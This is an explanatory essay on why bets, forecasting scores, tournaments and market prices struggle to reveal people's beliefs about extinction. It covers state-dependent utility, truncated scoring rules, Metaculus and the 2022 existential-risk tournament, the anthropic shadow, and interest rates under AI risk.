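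Bets can also misrepresent beliefs about an event that the person might survive. Someone might think that a nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening and would kill them in three cases out of four. If money keeps its normal value for survivors, λ is the chance of surviving the war, 0.25, and the person bets as if the probability of war were about 6%. If survivors would need money much more than people do now, λ would be higher, and the person could even bet as if war were more likely than they believe.

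A prepaid bet avoids the case λ = 0, but the observer then needs to know m, the worth of a dollar now compared with a dollar repaid later, which is similarly unknown. The 98.6% that Augenblick and colleagues inferred for Camping's followers is reliable only if, apart from the prophecy, they had the same use for money as the Adventists.

### Redescribing the prizes

Savage replied to Aumann that the prizes had been badly described. In his view, Mr. Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and my wife has died" and "$50 and my wife has lived", rather than between sums of money. Because these are different prizes, he can value them differently, and each can have one fixed utility wherever it occurs.

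Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning prizes to states, even impossible ones. Two states and two sums of money give four ordinary bets. The new description has four prizes, which can be assigned to the two states in sixteen ways. Twelve of these are impossible because they include something like "$50 and my wife has lived" in the state where she has died. For one's own death, we would have to ask people how much they would like to be alive with $50 in the state where they are dead.

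Baccelli also objects that redescribing the outcomes rules out state-dependent utility by definition everywhere, even in insurance, where nobody doubts that it occurs. Redescription is a sensible way to describe what people care about, but it gives us no way to infer their beliefs from their bets.

### Asking about hypothetical cases

If the difficulty is that bets reveal only the product of belief and utility, an obvious solution is to measure the utility separately and divide by it. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) does this with a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify the probabilities of the states. For instance, a football fan choosing between the stadium and the television can say which he would prefer if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain, without consulting his own opinion of the weather.

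The downhearted husband could answer a similar question. We ask him whether, if the operation had exactly a 50% chance of failing, he would rather have $100 if it fails or $50 if it succeeds. He is indifferent, so λ must be ½. The odds of failure implied by his real bets are 1 to 2, and dividing by ½ gives even odds, which is what he believes. This step relies on a consistency axiom, which requires him to rank prizes within a given state the same way in hypothetical lotteries as in real bets.

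The full method also requires comparisons between lotteries with different probabilities. The fan must say whether he'd rather sit in the stadium in the rain or at home in the sunshine, and Mr. Smith must compare having $100 and a living wife with having nothing and a dead one. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine facing such a choice, but argue that people make comparable ones, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, choosing between two different probabilities of dying. Baccelli objects that Mr. Smith's comparison presents his wife's survival and her death as certain at the same time, so no possible choice could correspond to it.

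Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, give a less demanding version, which requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with the preferences they would have under one hypothetical probability distribution. The analyst has to pick that distribution. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, point out that this choice is arbitrary, so the resulting probability need not be unique. They find that the more demanding system does give a unique probability.

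Even that system cannot determine the devastated husband's probability that his wife will die. We can ask him to suppose that she has died, and whether he would then prefer $100 to nothing. If he says no, her death is conatively null, and we know not to read his bets as confidence that she will live. But we learn from his bets only that the probability multiplied by the utility difference is zero, and from his answer that the utility difference is itself zero, so we cannot divide one by the other to find the probability. Karni and Schmeidler construct an example of this kind in which the probability of the state can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Their 2016 generalisation, also titled *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, has the same limit, since the probability is unique only across states in which some prizes are better than others.

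For a person who cares about nothing after their death, this repair can explain why the bets fail but doesn't offer a substitute for them. It works better for people with heirs, but when λ is small, slight differences in it change the answer a lot. If bets suggest a 1% chance of death, the true belief is about 50% if λ is 0.01 and about 34% if λ is 0.02, and few people could say which λ describes them.

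### Watching people change the risk

Drèze's approach allows for cases where the bettor can influence the event, which economists call *moral hazard*. This normally makes bets harder to interpret. If you offer an archer $100 for missing a target, he may take the bet because he intends to miss, whatever he thinks of his aim. But we can also learn how people compare the states from what they do to change a risk, which we can't learn from bets on fixed risks. The rescaling trick relies on dividing every act's probabilities by the same total. Once acts differ in their probabilities, the totals can differ too, and the rescaled beliefs and utilities may no longer predict the same choices.

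How fully choices reveal a person's probabilities depends on how much control the person has over the events. Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that choices identify the probabilities uniquely when the set of probabilities the person can bring about is rich enough, or "full-dimensional". Otherwise choices identify them only partially, and Dreze and Rustichini suggest going back to hypothetical preferences. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, is more sceptical and concludes that a bettor's influence over the events is, in general, not enough to overcome state-dependent utility.

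People have some control over their own risk of dying, so the approach looks more promising here than for Mr. Smith, who can do nothing about the operation. But a single precaution again reveals only a product, this time of the perceived reduction in risk and the value placed on survival. Someone who will pay at most $1,000 for a safety device may think it cuts the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and value their survival at $1 million, or think it cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 and value survival at $10 million. We would need to know one of these numbers to find the other. Hardly anyone has noticeable control over whether the world ends, so for that risk most people are in Mr. Smith's position.

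### Simply asking

One response is to stop trying to separate probability from utility. Their product is enough to predict a great deal of behaviour, and decision-makers don't need to infer their own beliefs from their bets. This is reasonable for an economist who wants to forecast insurance sales, but it doesn't help Mrs. Smith, who needs her husband's opinion for a decision of her own.

A researcher could simply ask someone what he believes. Economists have generally preferred to infer beliefs from choices, partly because they want to find beliefs that a person is prepared to act on. Asking assumes that people know what they believe and will say so honestly when nothing is at stake. The hypothetical method makes similar assumptions, since nobody can observe an impossible choice and the researcher has to take the person's word for what he would choose. Baccelli defends that method as at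 least partly grounded in real choices. But real choices provide no information about the probability of a conatively null event, so for such events the method loses this advantage over asking.

Baccelli's other example is an expert on a foreign election who expects a certain candidate to win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won by predicting it. Her bets would mislead a client about the likely winner, though she might give the right answer if the client simply asked her. Promising to pay her after the election for an accurate answer wouldn't help, because if she is right she won't care about the payment.

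## Forecasts of extinction and how they can be scored

Forecasting sites and tournaments ask people for forecasts and reward accuracy with points, money or prestige. This works well for elections and oil prices, but it fails for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the reward for having predicted it.

### Why scores normally reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but is free to report any probability q. The *Brier score* is a penalty equal to the squared error of the report, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of

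p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other part, (q − p)², is zero for an honest report and grows as q moves away from p. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true probability.

The *logarithmic score* is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

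−p·ln(q) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the lowest point is again at q = p. The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who assigns an event zero probability receives a Brier penalty of 1 if it happens, but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

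### Scoring only the worlds with survivors

If the event is extinction, the penalty for having missed it costs the forecaster nothing. The expected Brier penalty becomes (1 − p)q² and the expected logarithmic penalty becomes −(1 − p)·ln(1 − q). Both are zero at q = 0 and positive for every other report, whatever the forecaster believes. For someone who puts extinction at 20%, the expected penalties are:

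| Report q | Brier, all outcomes | Brier, survivors only | Logarithmic, all outcomes | Logarithmic, survivors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 0.008 | 0.545 | 0.084 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0.555 |

The infinite penalty that normally deters people from reporting zero falls only in worlds where nobody is left to pay it.

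Changing the scoring formula can't make people report their true probability of extinction, because only survivors receive the reward. Let g(q) be any reward that survivors receive for having reported q. For someone who puts the probability of extinction at p, the expected reward is (1 − p)·g(q). The same q maximises this whether p is 1% or 90%. An organiser could design g so that the best report is 30% instead of zero, but it would then be 30% for everyone, whatever they believed.

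Disasters that most people would survive distort forecasts much less. If a score is worth only a fraction λ as much to the forecaster after the disaster, the best report under the Brier score is the same distorted probability that small bets reveal. For a disaster that would kill one person in ten, λ might be 0.9, and a forecaster who believes the disaster has a 20% chance of happening does best by reporting about 18%.

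All of this assumes that forecasters care only about their score. Suppose a forecaster also dislikes misreporting and treats (q − p)² as a cost in itself, while the eventual score matters w times as much. Minimising (q − p)² + w(1 − p)q² gives

q = p / (1 + w(1 − p)).

Truncation distorts a forecast more when the forecaster cares more about the points, which is what w measures. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 20% reports 11% if w is 1, and 19.998% if w is 1 in 10,000.

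### Reputation

The effect on a forecaster's reputation is lopsided in the same way. A person who warns that the world will probably end by a certain date looks foolish if it survives and gets no credit if it ends. Even a useful warning can make the forecaster look wrong, since people may respond by preventing the disaster.

A high forecast of extinction can't later be credited as accurate, because no one would be left to score it. This doesn't mean that forecasters report lower numbers than they believe. A high forecast can embarrass them only if the world survives, so the more likely they think extinction is, the less reason they have to fear embarrassment. Someone who puts extinction at 90% expects to be embarrassed only one time in ten.

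Much of the reward for a forecast also comes before the date it concerns. An alarming number can attract attention and donations or push other people to act, which gives forecasters reasons to exaggerate. Wanting to prevent a disaster can also encourage accuracy. The prediction market question *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* acknowledges that people already have a strong incentive to give accurate information when it may help avert the destruction of everything they value.

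Some scoring rules accidentally reward exaggeration. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that the rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper, meaning that forecasters could improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. For example, suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. If the event happens, the question closes and the first two weeks' forecasts determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% at the start. Sempere and Lawsen add that a question about nuclear war, posed at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, might have had the same problem.

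They also quote a forecaster who admitted to gaming a question unrelated to extinction. He was in the top 1% on a site called CSET-Foretell, and the question was whether the US government would sue a big technology company by 2025. He wrote that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no would come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. This is good evidence that at least one skilled forecaster raised his probability because a yes would earn him points sooner.

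### The dispute over Metaculus

The user jzima (2017) posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In January 2025 the community forecast was 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 8%, from 1,285 forecasters. In October 2025 it was also 1%, from about 1,800 forecasters.

One user commented on the site that the best strategy for an extinction question was to enter the lowest possible probability, since nobody would care about the result if humanity went extinct. The user called this a "pseudo humorous comment". Linch, commenting on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post about Metaculus forecasts, warned that some forecasters seemed to take such remarks quite seriously, or were flippant about these questions for other reasons.

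Another commenter replied that the strategy makes little sense for a question about 2100. By then the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, the site will be gone or the points will be worthless, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. Someone estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares. The product is roughly 1 in 10,000. If w in the formula above is that small, the points have practically no effect on the reported forecast.

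This seems a good answer to the worry about gaming, but it also means that the points do nothing to encourage careful work. The answer is weaker for questions that close sooner, as the same commenter conceded. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, by will_aldred (2024), closes in 2036, when many of today's forecasters could still care about their scores. In October 2025 its forecast was 2%, from 142 people. That is no lower than the forecast for 2100, but comparing the two is a poor test of whether scoring affects forecasts, because this question assumes that artificial general intelligence has arrived. A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to scored and unscored versions of the same question.

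The figures are also more consistent than they first appear. *Is it so much to ask*, a post seeking a reliable estimate of existential risk, compares a 0.3% forecast of extinction with forecasts of 12.16% and 3.66% for a population decline of more than 95%. The 12.16% probably refers to a milder disaster, because the September 2023 forecasts in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, combined as if the causes were independent, give 12.16% for the loss of at least a tenth of humanity and about 3.7% for the loss of 95%. Losing 95% would still leave about 400 million people. In October 2025, only 44 Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below that number. Since 22% of 3.7% is about 0.8%, a forecast of about 1% for extinction fits reasonably well.

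The fit doesn't rule out shading, because shading would lower the forecast for near-extinction too. The 1,800 forecasters also didn't necessarily make independent judgments. Sempere and Lawsen point out that Metaculus rewarded people for answering many questions. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months by mindlessly copying the community median.

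### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* divides forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If a forecaster reports q and the other group's median is m, the penalty is (q − m)². Organisers can apply this penalty as soon as the forecasts are in, whereas no one would be left to apply a penalty that depended on extinction occurring.

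The method encourages honesty only if people expect the other group to try to get the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a *Schelling point*, an answer people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and all win a prize if their answers match. Any shared answer is stable, including zero, because whoever deviates loses the prize. Zero and 100 million stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and if everyone who does it reaches the same answer.

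In an experiment in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The Brier group could win $100 prizes for low Brier scores, the reciprocal group for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments), and the control group by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a measure that used the forecasters' whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

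So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring does. But these questions had answers within four weeks and plenty of data behind them, so participants had good reason to expect the superforecasters to be close to the truth. Forecasters would have much less reason to expect that on questions about extinction.

A forecaster who puts extinction at 10% but expects the other team to say 1% earns more by predicting 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong track records should not expect their peers to be biased. They also argue that private information matters little in large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This reasoning applies to facts that everybody would accept on seeing them, but all 50 people can read an argument about extinction and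 still reject it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the largest attempt to use the method on extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts). They made their own forecasts, explained their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers over four stages. They also predicted what other participants would say.

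Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raised the objection that nobody can collect a prize after extinction, and explained how the organisers tried to address it. Most of the money instead rewarded persuading fellow participants, predicting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, and guessing other people's forecasts.

The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

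| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the AI rows specialised in AI. All the forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

Experts and superforecasters had months to compare arguments and could win prizes for persuasion, but few changed their minds. Their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight. This is a problem for reciprocal scoring, which relies on careful people reaching roughly the same answer.

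The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. They may have had better judgment. Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so participants whose views were close to the median would have predicted it well without any special insight into the risk. We can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

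Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found evidence of a pull in the opposite direction to the one truncation predicts. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassment. On this account, the absence of feedback lets people move towards what they already thought, rather than pushing everyone's forecast towards zero. The same pattern could arise if worried participants believed that the danger was decades away.

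According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and most of these came from superforecasters. An ordinary score would reward an answer of zero under truncation, but forecasters had no incentive to give it under reciprocal scoring, because the group medians were above zero. The zeros more likely came from rounding, carelessness or sincere disbelief than from an attempt to score well.

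The wording of the question may affect forecasts more than any of these incentives. In the institute's surveys of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the survey used odds and different examples instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters were probably less easily swayed by wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

### Scoring people on nearer questions

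A simpler approach is to score people on questions that will be answered soon and give more weight to the extinction forecasts of those who do well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that the most useful people in such tournaments will probably be those who update quickly on near-term events, and so help governments adjust policy in time, rather than visionaries with a long view. Forecasters receive all their payoffs while they are alive, so truncation isn't a problem. But it is hard to know whether skill on near-term questions carries over to distant ones.

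The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. It examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

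Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These results count somewhat against the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI if it rested on an expectation of slow progress, but a person can expect rapid progress and still think extinction very unlikely. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

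### Refuge tickets and judgments in hindsight

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested selling tradable tickets to a refuge. A ticket holder who foresees a catastrophe gets a place in the refuge, which would be valuable when money is worthless. Traders who expect other people to become more worried can also buy tickets now and sell them later at a profit.

The price still doesn't give a probability directly, because it reflects a product, as it did for the safety device in the previous section. To a buyer, a ticket is worth roughly

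p × s × V,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, s is how much the ticket improves the holder's chance of living through it, and V is the amount of money that survival is worth to the buyer. Changes in price are easier to interpret. If the price doubles in a week while the refuge and its customers stay the same, the buyers have probably become about twice as worried.

Tickets can't be used to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that would also kill everyone in the refuge, because s is then zero and the ticket is worthless however likely the catastrophe is. They work best for disasters that would kill most people but leave a few well-prepared survivors.

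Another approach is the prediction-market question about retroactive survival odds. If humanity still exists in 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely survival to that date had been as of 2024, and the market will pay out on their estimate. The payout can therefore differ between worlds where humanity survives, depending, for example, on how many narrow escapes the century contained.

Even a perfect panel would give too low a number on average. Suppose forecasters think the century is equally likely to be safe, with a 1% risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. Their overall probability of extinction is 25.5%. A panel is less likely to exist after a dangerous century, so only about 34% of the worlds that reach 2100 had one. A panel that could tell which kind of century it had been would give an average answer of about 17%, and forecasters who wanted to match it would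 report that instead of 25.5%.

The same problem affects a scheme that breaks a long question into short steps. Organisers could ask forecasters to predict what probability people will give, five years from now, to extinction by 2100, and score them against that later estimate. But only survivors can give the estimate, so it leaves out the risk of extinction during the five years. Repeating the step until 2100 leaves out the risk in every period, and the survivors in 2100 will put the probability at zero.

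### What a record of failed forecasts shows

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't ended. Anyone able to read such a record would find that every forecast of extinction had failed, even if the danger had been very high. Sceptics nonetheless often cite the record as a reason to dismiss new warnings.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) developed this thought in *Anthropic Shadow*, a paper about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Let P be the probability that a disaster strikes in some past period, and Q the probability that it would have prevented us from existing if it had. Among the worlds that contain observers, the share with such a disaster in their past is

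P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening (P) and a 90% chance of killing all observers if it does (Q). Only 9% of the worlds that still have observers will then have the disaster in their record, so observers who estimated the risk by counting past disasters would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches 1, that share falls to zero whatever P is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that we can't take reassurance from history about disasters that would certainly have wiped us out.

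Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias our estimates of the risk, because our survival is evidence about it. If 1,000 planets are safe and another 1,000 each face a 90% risk of destruction, all of the safe planets and about 100 of the dangerous ones will survive, so about 9% of the surviving planets will be dangerous ones. An inhabitant of a surviving planet who initially thought the two kinds were equally likely should therefore lower the probability of being on a dangerous planet from 50% to about 9%.

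The disagreement is about whether we should take our existence as given before looking at the record. If we do, we learn nothing from a clean record about disasters with Q = 1, since we were bound to find one. If we don't, the probability that we exist and have a clean record is 1 − P whatever Q is, and we can learn from the record in the ordinary way. The planets example supports Thomas, provided that the original 50% applied to all the planets. If it applied only to planets that still had inhabitants, it would already account for survival, and lowering it again would count the same evidence twice.

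On Thomas's view, failed forecasts of doom are evidence against the forecasters, but the strength of that evidence depends on the probability they gave. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a forecaster's probability q was right and that there was no danger. Survival then lowers the odds that the forecaster was right from 1 to 1 − q.

| Forecast of extinction by a date now past | Probability that the forecaster was right, after survival |
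|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% |

Harold Camping was certain about May 2011, so his forecast belongs at the bottom of the table, and its failure came close to refuting him. Someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction has hardly lost any credibility. If that person made the same forecast for ten separate periods and humanity survived them all, the probability that their numbers were right would fall to 26%.

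Forecasts for 2100 have barely been tested this way. If the AI experts' 3% estimate in the 2022 tournament is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it implies a risk of about 0.15% in the first four years. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected humanity to survive to 2026, so its survival is almost no evidence for one group's estimate over the other's.

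## Market prices under a threat of extinction

Investors act on their expectations when they trade, so people have tried to infer the risk of catastrophe from share prices and interest rates. Art Cashin, a veteran of the New York Stock Exchange, told a story that explains why share prices can mislead. In his written version, *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea*, he was 18 when a rumour spread near the close of trading that Soviet missiles were in the air. Prices dived, and Cashin tried to sell but failed. At a nearby bar, an older trader known as Professor Jack told him that traders should buy on a rumour of missiles, because if the rumour is true "the trade will never clear" and everyone will be dead.

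The details vary between tellings. In a spoken version quoted by Today in the Markets, Cashin was 19 or 20 and hoped to bet $100 that prices would fall. In the version that Benzinga reports, the missiles were due in 11 minutes and his boss gave the advice. The story is therefore poor evidence of what happened that day, but Jack's reasoning can be checked without it.

Suppose a share falls from $100 to $90 on the rumour and will return to $100 if the rumour is false. A trader can buy it, do nothing or *sell short*, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later to return to the lender.

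| Trade at $90 | Rumour false | Rumour true, everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +$10 | $0 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Sell short | −$10 | $0 |

The trader's death is equally bad in every row, so it cancels out. Buying is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, whether the rumour has a 1% or a 99% chance of being true.

The table leaves out wars that the trader might survive. If a limited war pushed the share down to $50, someone who bought at $90 would lose $40. Buying would then pay only if a false alarm was more than four times as likely as such a war. Jack's advice is sound if the catastrophe would kill everybody, but much riskier if traders could survive it and be left in financial ruin.

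### Selling short before the end

A short seller who correctly predicts extinction benefits only if prices fall early enough to spend the profit. Suppose someone sells a share short at $100, two years before a catastrophe. If other investors become worried a year later and the price drops to $60, the short seller gains $40 and has a year to spend it. If nobody else worries until the last day, the short seller gains nothing. The price might also rise to $200 first, and the lender could then demand more collateral and force the short seller to close the position at a loss.

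An essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon about betting on AI doom makes the same point. People who expect doom but don't bet on it must believe both that they are right and that they can't convince others in time. The essay suggests repeatedly buying long-dated put options, which gain value when prices fall and can lose no more than they cost. But its author came to accept that no bet is available if the disaster comes without warning.

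Some people who fear AI say they did act on their beliefs, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. As the essay notes, this is a bet that AI will become powerful, not that it will be deadly. It can be a sensible trade for someone who expects both, since the shares may keep rising until shortly before extinction.

### Share prices in October 1962

*Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) studies how investors behaved during the Cuban missile crisis. It uses daily share prices from 1960 to 1965 for the United States, Canada and Mexico. Burdekin and Siklos collected the Canadian and Mexican prices by hand from newspapers.

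The American stock market fell on 23 October 1962, the day after President Kennedy announced the Cuban missile crisis on television, and a statistical test on that year's data finds a break in the series on that date. But the market had fallen further on some days in May and June. Canadian shares had eleven worse days in the sample than the 23rd, and Mexican shares rose that day. In the simplest model, the thirteen days of the crisis had no significant effect on returns in any of the three countries. In a model that allows for changing volatility, the crisis lowered American returns by about 0.4 percentage points a day.

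Burdekin and Siklos found a stronger effect on the worst 1% of days, when a one-unit rise in their measure of uncertainty went with returns 1.1 to 1.3 points lower in all three countries. But they calculated that measure from American share returns over three-day periods, so it isn't independent evidence that investors feared a war.

Lars Christensen, chief analyst at Danske Bank, thought the market's calm showed that the crisis was less dangerous than people remember. According to City A.M.'s *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened*, he argued that shares would have dropped "like a stone" if the world had been on the brink of all-out war. Burdekin and Siklos also think investors considered a nuclear exchange very unlikely. But they point out that nobody could hedge against annihilation, which weakens the inference from calm prices to low risk. If traders reasoned like Professor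 Jack, prices would have stayed steady no matter how likely traders thought annihilation was.

Investors seem to have considered a war they might survive. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a study by Finer (2021), which found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. The location of a company's headquarters matters only to an investor who expects to be alive and trading after an attack.

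Behaviour outside the market also suggests that people were worried. Burdekin and Siklos cite Raschky and Wang (2017), who found that fertility rose nine months after the crisis in states closer to Cuba. The effect was small, with an increase of nearly 0.2 children per thousand women in Florida, but it fits the idea that people who might die soon care less about the future.

### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

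Jack gives up nothing by making his trade, because a trader with minutes to live has no better use for the money. Someone who expects extinction within a decade can spend their savings now, so they will lend them out only if the interest rate makes up for the chance that extinction comes before they can use the repayment.

Economists describe this with a version of the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

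- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the extra weight people give to the present even when they face no danger.
- δ is the annual probability of extinction.
- g is the annual growth of consumption per person.
- γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ, but separating the two makes the effect of extinction easier to see. Someone who lends $1 for a year gets back 1 + r if the world survives, which has probability 1 − δ. By then they are richer, so each dollar is worth less to them by a factor of (1 + g)^γ, and impatience reduces its value by a further factor of 1 + ρ. They are indifferent between lending and spending when

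1 = (1 − δ)(1 + r) / [(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ].

When the rates are small, this approximately equals the sum above. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. An annual extinction risk of 5% raises it to 8%, or 8.4% without the approximation. The difference is large for long loans. A promise of $100 in thirty years is worth $41 today at 3% and $10 at 8%.

Extinction would make shares and bonds equally worthless, so fear of it gives investors a reason to spend rather than hold either, but no reason to prefer one to the other. Interest rates are therefore a better place to look for that fear than the price of shares relative to bonds.

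A danger that will pass quickly should mainly affect short-term rates. If investors had thought in October 1962 that there was a 5% chance of everyone dying within the week, the value of all later payments would have fallen by 5%. That would have added about 10 percentage points to the annual yield on a six-month government bill, but only half a point to the yield on a ten-year bond. The gap between the ten-year and six-month yields would have shrunk by almost 10 points. The gap was fairly stable in Burdekin and Siklos's data, apart from some sharp one-day rises.

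This could mean that investors thought the risk was far below 5%. But the calculation assumes that they could have put thirty years' savings to good use within a week, which people can't do. The equation is more useful for a danger that lasts long enough for people to change how they live.

### Do people who expect to die save less?

Chow and colleagues collect several studies of how the risk of an early death affects saving. The most convincing come from Malawi, where Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS treatment that reached different places at different times. The treatment raised life expectancy, and people saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, also in Malawi, Ciancio and colleagues (2020) corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learned they could expect to live longer invested more in farming and livestock.

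Two American studies also link shorter expected lives to less investment in the future. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found in survey data that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, after controlling for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and social and economic circumstances. This is only a correlation, and poor health, for example, might both shorten life and make saving harder. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they carried it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

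These people faced only their own deaths, so some could still save for their children. People who expected extinction would lack that motive too, and might cut their saving by more.

The evidence on fear of nuclear war is much thinner. Russett and Slemrod (1993) used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. Chow and colleagues say the study linked greater fear of nuclear war to higher saving, but they probably meant lower saving, since they cite it in support of a theory that predicts lower saving. They also describe a comparison of 19 developed countries in the 1980s, in which national saving tended to be lower where the public thought nuclear war more likely. Neither result can show that fear caused people to save less.

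### AI and bond yields

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the equation to AI that transforms the economy. If such AI will kill everyone, δ is high before it arrives, and if it will make everyone rich, g is high. Investors who expect either outcome should want to save less now. The paper defines a transformative boom as growth above 30% a year, which would put the interest rate at about 31% with ρ = 1% and γ = 1. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

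The paper's data support the claim that real interest rates rise with expected growth. For inflation-linked bonds, a ten-year growth forecast one percentage point higher went with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample with more countries, where real rates had to be estimated from inflation forecasts, the figure was only 0.2 points, and growth explained about 1% of the variation. These regressions don't test whether fear of extinction raises interest rates, so that claim depends on the theory and the studies of saving.

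In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, July 2026 version) looked for a more direct reaction in US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors feared extinction or expected a boom, impressive new models should have raised yields.

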